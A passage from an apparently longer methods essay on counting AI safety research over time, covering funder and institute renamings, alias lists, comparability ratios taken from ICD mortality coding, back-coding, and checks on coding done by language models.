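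Sorting the grants by title would help, but many would fit two groups. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page listed 25 grants shortly before the renaming. At least four of them, together worth about $1.7 million, could reasonably count as field-building or as something else. One is for "AI Governance Field-building" and another for a "Red-teaming Bootcamp", where people would learn to look for flaws in AI models. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, writes in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that it expects many grants to have "both direct and capacity-building components".

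The old focus areas were not applied consistently either. ML4Good received two grants with the same title, the $140,382 grant under the AI heading and one of $954,911 under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Someone who looked only at the AI category would find about an eighth of this money. The AI category also included two grants, worth $2.9 million, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general.

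A fair comparison over time would therefore require reading the grant descriptions and allowing a grant to belong to more than one group. Even then, researchers would often have to guess how much of a mixed grant went to each part.

### Searching for a funder that has changed its name

The conference tracker looked for links to safety organizations in papers' acknowledgments, where researchers usually thank their funders. A search that includes a funder's old name, "Open Philanthropy", but not its new one, "Coefficient Giving", will gradually stop finding papers by its grantees.

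This table uses invented numbers:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with only the old name | 100 | 66 | 18 |
| Papers with both names | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Papers with only the new name | 0 | 33 | 90 |
| All papers thanking the funder | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Found by searching for "Open Philanthropy" | 100 | 77 | 30 |
| Found by searching for either name | 100 | 110 | 120 |

The search for the old name shows a fall of 70%, although the number of papers acknowledging the funder rose by 20%. The fall would probably take several years, since research can appear long after the grant that paid for it, and some authors will use the name the funder had when it awarded the grant. A gradual decline is harder to recognize as a mistake than a sudden drop to zero, which would make most people check for a change of name, because it looks as if the funder is losing interest.

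A list of all the names a funder has used solves this problem. The searcher looks for every name on the list and counts each paper once. Adding the totals from two separate searches would give 132 papers for 2027 instead of 120, because 12 papers mention both names and would be counted twice.

The funder was once called the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, but a search for "Open Philanthropy" will find that name too. "Open Phil" is a common short form, and users of the Effective Altruism Forum have already suggested "CoGi" and "co-eff" for the new name. Some people just use "Coefficient", but a search of whole papers for that word would match every mention of a correlation coefficient, so it is safer to search only the acknowledgments and read the matches. Good Ventures should have its own entry in the list because it is a separate foundation.

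Funds that replace one another shouldn't automatically share an entry. EA Funds, a grantmaker connected to the effective altruism movement, closed its Long-Term Future Fund after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page says that it launched the new fund "in its stead". *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a distinct fund with a new team and a scope that overlaps substantially but not exactly with the old one. Treating the two as one funder would hide the change of team, but treating them as unrelated would make support for some of the same work appear to stop and start again.

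Names can also change in old documents. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped start Open Philanthropy, has a page dated September 2017 whose title now includes "Coefficient Giving", a name the funder adopted eight years later (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell notes that it updated the page in December 2025. A program that recorded only the publication date would count the page as a use of the new name in 2017.

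### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

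Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, however, called the renaming a significant shift in mission and said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described it as a significant departure from the institute's founding mandate of November 2023.

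Infosecurity Magazine's description is too narrow. It leaves out other risks in the announcement, and ten days later Kyle told Parliament that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He called the institute critical to dealing with the risks he described. Systems escaping their developers' control are a central concern of alignment research, so it would be hard to justify a count that stopped treating the institute as part of AI safety in February 2025.

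The exclusion of bias is stronger evidence that the institute's mandate changed. Its significance depends on what work the institute had been doing on bias, which the announcement does not mention, and on the definition of safety. ETO includes bias in AI safety, so by its definition the institute gave up part of the field, whereas Silva and Oduro treat bias as a neighboring subject.

### The American center

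The American change went further. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025) announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

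CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement and technical standards, and kept important safety tasks. The US Department of Commerce asked it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But the department also asked it to assess international competition in AI, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

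| Check | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | New team on criminal misuse; no announced cuts | Still within NIST; effect on staff unclear |
| Methods | Testing of AI models continued | Testing of AI models remained a task |
| Outputs | Evidence on serious risks, with more on crime | Tests, guidelines and voluntary standards, plus assessments of foreign AI |
| Budget | No figures in the announcement | No figures in the announcement |
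| Stated aim | Security and protection from crime, without bias | Security, innovation and American competitiveness |

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (2025) argued that the change marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. Both views can be right if CAISI continues to test models but the government values the tests for different reasons. The statement MacKenzie quoted is a better guide to the testing, but Carvao seems right about the mandate, since resisting foreign regulation isn't safety research under any of the definitions used in the paper counts.

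The two governments also described dangerous behavior by AI systems differently. Kyle raised the possibility of risks from models in general. Lutnick's department mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" in connection with adversaries' systems, and its emphasis on demonstrable risks might leave less room for research on dangers that nobody has yet observed. CAISI could still study those dangers, but the emphasis makes it harder to classify than the British institute. Its testing after June 2025 belongs in a count of safety research, but counting all of its staff as safety researchers would probably overestimate the work.

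The British and American institutes both used the initials "AISI". The British institute still does, but the American one now uses "CAISI". In a search for "AI Safety Institute", both would seem to disappear after their name changes. A search for "AISI" that also matched longer words containing it would keep finding both, but would need the country to tell their earlier papers apart.

### An instruction about words

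The US government changed some of the language it used with outside researchers before it renamed the institute. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement. In the new version, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

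A partner could respond by relabeling the same experiments. But Knight also reported that the earlier agreement had encouraged work on discriminatory behavior in models. Removing that encouragement could change which projects researchers take on, not just how they label them.

The reported instruction concerned an agreement with partners and was not a general ban on publishing about AI safety. A fall in the use of "AI safety" after March 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that the instruction had an effect, unless partners changed their wording more than similar researchers who had no such agreement. The comparison would also need to cover their methods, because a keyword search could not distinguish a partner who stopped studying discrimination from one who only stopped using the word "fairness".

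### International bodies and "super intelligence"

Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical organizations that "aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A little over a year later, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributed the change to evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with AI.

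The renamed network had the same members as at its launch, and they had been exchanging knowledge about evaluation since then. Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network later met in Seoul to continue developing good practice in evaluation. The name change looks mostly like relabeling, though the narrower name could eventually lead members to leave out safety work that doesn't involve measurement.

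Between February and December 2025, all three of these bodies dropped "safety" from their names, but all three still existed. A chart that counted names containing "safety" would look like a collapse in public AI safety institutions.

In 2026 the US government adopted another label, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", for its AI talks with China, as Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Someone listing government initiatives from both countries' announcements could easily enter the talks twice, and a search for "AI safety" in their titles would miss them under either name.

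Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that the accord covered internal controls and an outside auditor. OpenAI's Superalignment team had used "superintelligence" for future systems, but companies could apply the accord's controls to models they already have. A count of superintelligence policies that included the accord would therefore also include ordinary corporate oversight.

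## How to compare years when the categories have changed

If a funder has changed its name, a list of its old and new names is enough to correct the count. When the categories have changed, correcting the count takes more work, sometimes as much as rereading every paper from earlier years. It makes sense to start with the method that takes the least work and still solves the problem.

### Lists of names, saved pages and a fixed codebook

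An alias list takes a few hours to make and works well for funders, institutes and teams. Other fields use similar lists. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, studied whom German Twitter users attack, and merged "Laschet", "Armin Laschet" and "Kanzler Laschet" by hand as three names for the same politician. Some names are too vague to merge. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched the AI models named in medical papers to specific versions and had to discard mentions of just "ChatGPT" or "Claude".

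An alias list can't correct for a word that has changed its meaning, like "policy" on OpenAI's website. An alias list is also risky for research topics, because listing "superalignment" and "scalable oversight" as aliases assumes that they are the same work, which is usually what needs to be established.

Analysts can use archived copies of web pages to find labels that changed after publication, such as OpenAI's "Safety & Alignment" tag. These copies are free, but public archives save pages irregularly and can miss items that appear only after a click. An analyst who plans to repeat a count should save the pages and the data on the day of the first count, so that a year later they can tell new items from old ones that have moved. A saved page still shows only how an organization labeled its work, so the five checks remain necessary.

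A codebook is a written definition of each category, with examples and rules for borderline cases. Writing a good one can take days of argument. If whoever counts the papers uses the same codebook for every year, the category boundaries can't change partway through the series.

But coders may apply the same codebook less reliably to some years than to others. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had student assistants judge whether statements expressed solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62 on the first batch and 0.47 on a second batch of mostly older texts, although the procedure and four of the five coders were the same. The debates go back to 1867, so the effect should be smaller for ten years of AI papers.

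A fixed codebook also becomes outdated. One written in 2019 would have no obvious category for research on chatbot personas, and more and more papers would end up under "other". Eventually, whoever is counting the papers has to change the categories and find a way to connect the old series to the new one.

### Coding one year under both schemes

Health statisticians have long had to compare years in which the categories differ. They classify deaths using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has gone through ten revisions since 1900, and each revision moves some deaths from one cause to another. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onward.

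To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996, which already had a cause under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. They managed this for 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. For each cause they then calculated

comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision ÷ deaths under the old revision

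Influenza and pneumonia accounted for 72,371 of these deaths under the ninth revision and 50,526 under the tenth, a ratio of 0.6982. The rules of the tenth revision treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more diseases, so coders more often record the other disease as the underlying cause. Without a correction, deaths from influenza and pneumonia seem to fall by 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 number by the ratio gives 64,144, which reduces the fall to 0.7%.

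*Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives an almost identical final ratio for influenza and pneumonia, 0.6974. The highest ratio on the page is 1.5812, for Alzheimer's disease. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* used the same design with Canadian deaths from 1999.

The method works for research too. Suppose a yearly review lists 25 "alignment" outputs in 2023 and 30 in 2024, then adopts a narrower definition and lists 27 in 2025, an apparent fall of 10%. The reviewers apply the new definition to the 30 outputs from 2024 and find that 24 still qualify. The comparability ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8.

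| "Alignment" outputs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 25 | 30 | – |
| New definition | – | 24 | 27 |
| Comparable series | 20 (25 × 0.8) | 24 | 27 |

The apparent fall of 10% becomes a rise of 12.5%, from 24 to 27. This correction is reliable because the reviewers counted 2024 under the new definition. The figure of 20 for 2023 is less reliable because it assumes the new definition would also have excluded a fifth of that year's outputs. Suppose all six outputs excluded from 2024 were about character training, and 2023 had only one such output. The correct number for 2023 would then be 24, and alignment research would have been flat from 2023 to 2024 instead of growing by 20%.

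The same assumption caused a problem in the mortality statistics. Under the ninth revision, coders put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, while under the tenth they count it as Alzheimer's disease. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths recorded as presenile dementia rose by 32%, but those recorded as Alzheimer's disease by only 6%. The ratio based on 1996 deaths was 1.55, but Anderson and colleagues estimated that 1998 deaths would have given at least 1.69. A ratio becomes outdated when the items that change category grow faster or slower than the rest, and subjects within AI safety have grown at very different rates. It is therefore best to recode the year right next to the break, plus a sample from one other year to see whether the ratio is stable.

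The mortality studies offer several other lessons for counts of research:

- Both definitions have to be applied to the same list of papers. Anderson and colleagues took care not to mix the effect of the new revision with the effect of a new summary list of causes. If a review also searches more sources in the year it changes its definition, dividing one published total by another would combine the two effects.
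- A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that little has changed. The ratio for all cancers was 1.0068, although substantial numbers of deaths moved into and out of the category. In the example above, 24 could mean that six outputs left, or that 15 left and nine others joined. A table showing where each item moved would settle this.
- A rule for one ambiguous case can matter a great deal. Under the tenth revision, coders could no longer assume that a vehicle in a road accident was a motor vehicle, and the ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85. When US officials decided that an accident on a road was enough, it rose to 0.98.
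- A ratio for a whole field may be wrong for part of it. CDC warns against applying its national ratios to groups defined by age, race or sex. By the same logic, a ratio calculated for all alignment papers shouldn't be used to adjust the output of one laboratory.

Small numbers also make the ratio imprecise. In the 1996 sample, only 33 deaths were attributed to syphilis under the ninth revision and 21 under the tenth, which gives a ratio of 0.64 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.87. Research categories are often about this small.

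Even when the ratio is precise, counts still vary by chance from year to year. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives the state's adjusted number of septicemia deaths for 1998 as 379, with a range of about 375 to 383. That range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio, while chance alone could easily move a count of this size by 38 in either direction. A rise from 24 to 27 outputs is also well within what chance could produce. The recoding therefore shows that the 10% fall came from the new definition, but the rise is too small to show that alignment research grew.

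### New categories and back-coding

The comparability ratio does not work for a new category. Suppose the reviewers also create a category for character training and find four such outputs in 2024. The old scheme had no such category, so the ratio would be four divided by zero. The 2023 total under the old scheme is also zero, so multiplying it by any ratio would still give zero.

Anderson and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. The new summary list of causes had separate entries for pancreatic cancer and *Salmonella* infections, and the old one did not. The ninth revision had detailed codes for both, so they used those codes to rebuild the new categories. CDC similarly recalculated death rates for 1980 to 1998 from the old codes that best matched the new categories. AI safety papers rarely have such detailed codes. If a reviewer filed a 2023 paper under "iterative alignment",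 the label doesn't show whether the work involved a model's character, so someone has to read the paper again.

Back-coding means reclassifying the papers from every earlier year under one set of categories. This avoids having to assume that the ratio between counts under the old and new categories stays constant. The main drawback is the time it takes. At five minutes each, the roughly 800 links in Arb's 2025 review would take about 67 hours. Coding a random sample from each year is faster, but a sample of 50 papers could easily contain none from a small category.

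Back-coding can't find work that the original search missed. Rereading everything in Arb's 2024 edition, for example, would not find Anthropic's character training, which that edition left out. To find such work, the reviewers would have to repeat the search too.

Back-coding also applies today's definitions to past research. A 2026 codebook can show how much research from 2019 would now count as AI safety, but measuring how much counted at the time would require a codebook based on 2019 definitions.

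### Language models as coders

A language model can classify thousands of old papers in a few hours, so back-coding takes much less work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons to check the results year by year.

Old texts are harder to classify. Kostikova and colleagues scored models with macro-F1, which averages accuracy across categories and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.71 on the first batch of parliamentary statements and 0.58 on the older one. People's scores fell similarly, from 0.78 to 0.58. However, the models' errors on the oldest texts leaned more heavily toward choosing "none". The same tendency with early AI papers would exaggerate the growth since then. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies of hate speech classifiers found sharp drops in accuracy on texts written long before or after the training data. Those studies were about modern social media, so the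 problem can appear without a century of language change.

Models may also make old material more like present-day language. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that tried to reproduce parts of the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus* filled them with modern vocabulary, and the words it missed tended to be rarer today. This is only suggestive, because writing a thesaurus entry is quite different from classifying a paper.

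*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model's errors can distort later analyses even when it codes individual texts accurately. In the parliamentary study, the open model gpt-oss-120B matched human coders at identifying detailed types of solidarity, but its trends for these types correlated with the human trends at only 0.49 on average. Having several models vote helped little because they made many of the same mistakes. When the three-model vote was wrong, all three models were wrong 67% of the time.

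Kostikova and colleagues got better trends by combining the models' answers with a sample that people had coded. In a simplified form, their correction for each item is

corrected value = model's value + (R ÷ π) × (human value – model's value)

R is 1 if a person has coded the item and 0 if not, and π is the share of that period's items that people coded. Suppose a model finds 20 safety papers among 1,000 from 2019. A person checks a random 100, finds one safety paper that the model missed, and otherwise agrees with the model. Here π is 0.1, so each checked paper stands for ten, and the missed paper raises the corrected total to 30. With hand-coded samples from every decade, the method raised the average correlation for the detailed types from 0.54 to 0.76 and cut the typical error from 8.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

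Such a correction can also depend heavily on which papers are sampled. In the example, if the sample had happened to include two missed papers, the corrected total would have been 40. The problem is worse for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that measuring a low false positive rate requires a person to check many items that don't belong in the category. If the rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a check of 200 unrelated papers would find about one error before the change and two after it, a difference too small to notice.

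The hand-labeled sample has to cover every year, because a model's errors can change over time. Pournaki and Olbrich corrected their results with 1,000 hand-labeled tweets from 28 months, an average of about 36 a month. That sample is large enough for an overall correction, but too small to show whether the model did worse in some months than others.

A better example is *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers have used the verb "consider" since the 1820s. It found that the model's errors did not cluster in particular decades and that correcting them all would hardly change the results. Each category also needs its own check. In *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature* (2025), a study of where species names come from, the model matched the trend from human labels well for names based on places or people,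 but was less reliable for names based on ecology and behavior.

The choice of model and the wording of the instructions can change the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of them. Someone free to choose among the models and prompts could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Most of the hypotheses compared groups, not years, but asking whether 2025 had a larger share of safety papers than 2023 is the same kind of test.

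Baumann and colleagues found that using just 100 human labels and no model kept the false positive rate at around 10%. Corrections like the one above also reduced false positives, but they missed more real effects. When a trend is small, the data may not be enough to show whether it is real.

Finally, the model may no longer be available next year. Wolfrath and colleagues examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an attempt to access the 15 models named in the study. Ten were no longer available, some of them about a month after the measurements.

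An analyst who has to change models should run both on the same year's papers before the old one becomes unavailable, and calculate a comparability ratio for the switch. Recoding every year's papers with the new model is better still, and usually affordable. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Even an unchanged model may make different errors over time, since a model from 2026 may misread papers from 2030.

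### Reporting a range

All these methods still require the analyst to choose a definition. The analyst can instead code every year under two or three reasonable definitions and report all the results. This multiplies the coding, so it takes the most work of any method if people do the coding.

In the earlier example, the new definition gives a rise of 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. Suppose the reviewers also code 2025 under the old definition and find 32 outputs, compared with 30 the year before. That is a rise of 7%, so the count went up under both definitions. If they instead find 28, the count fell by 7% under the old definition, and any statement about the direction of the trend needs to name the definition used.

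The analyst should choose the definitions before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to leave out an inconvenient one. The range of results shows how much the answer depends on the definitions tried. It is not a confidence interval, and it will be too narrow if all the definitions miss the same kind of work.

### A checklist for claims about a shift over several years

1. What did the analyst count? Papers, people, grants and mentions of a word can move in different directions.
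2. Who assigned the labels, and could anyone have changed them later?
3. Did the definition, the sources searched or the classifier change during the period? If so, did anyone code at least one year both ways?
4. How many items were there in the first year? Growth from nine papers means much less than growth from 900.
5. If the claim is about a share, what happened to the number?
6. Did people check the coding separately for early and late years?
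7. Does the direction stay the same under another reasonable definition?
8. Is there evidence apart from the label that the people, methods, outputs, budget or aim changed?
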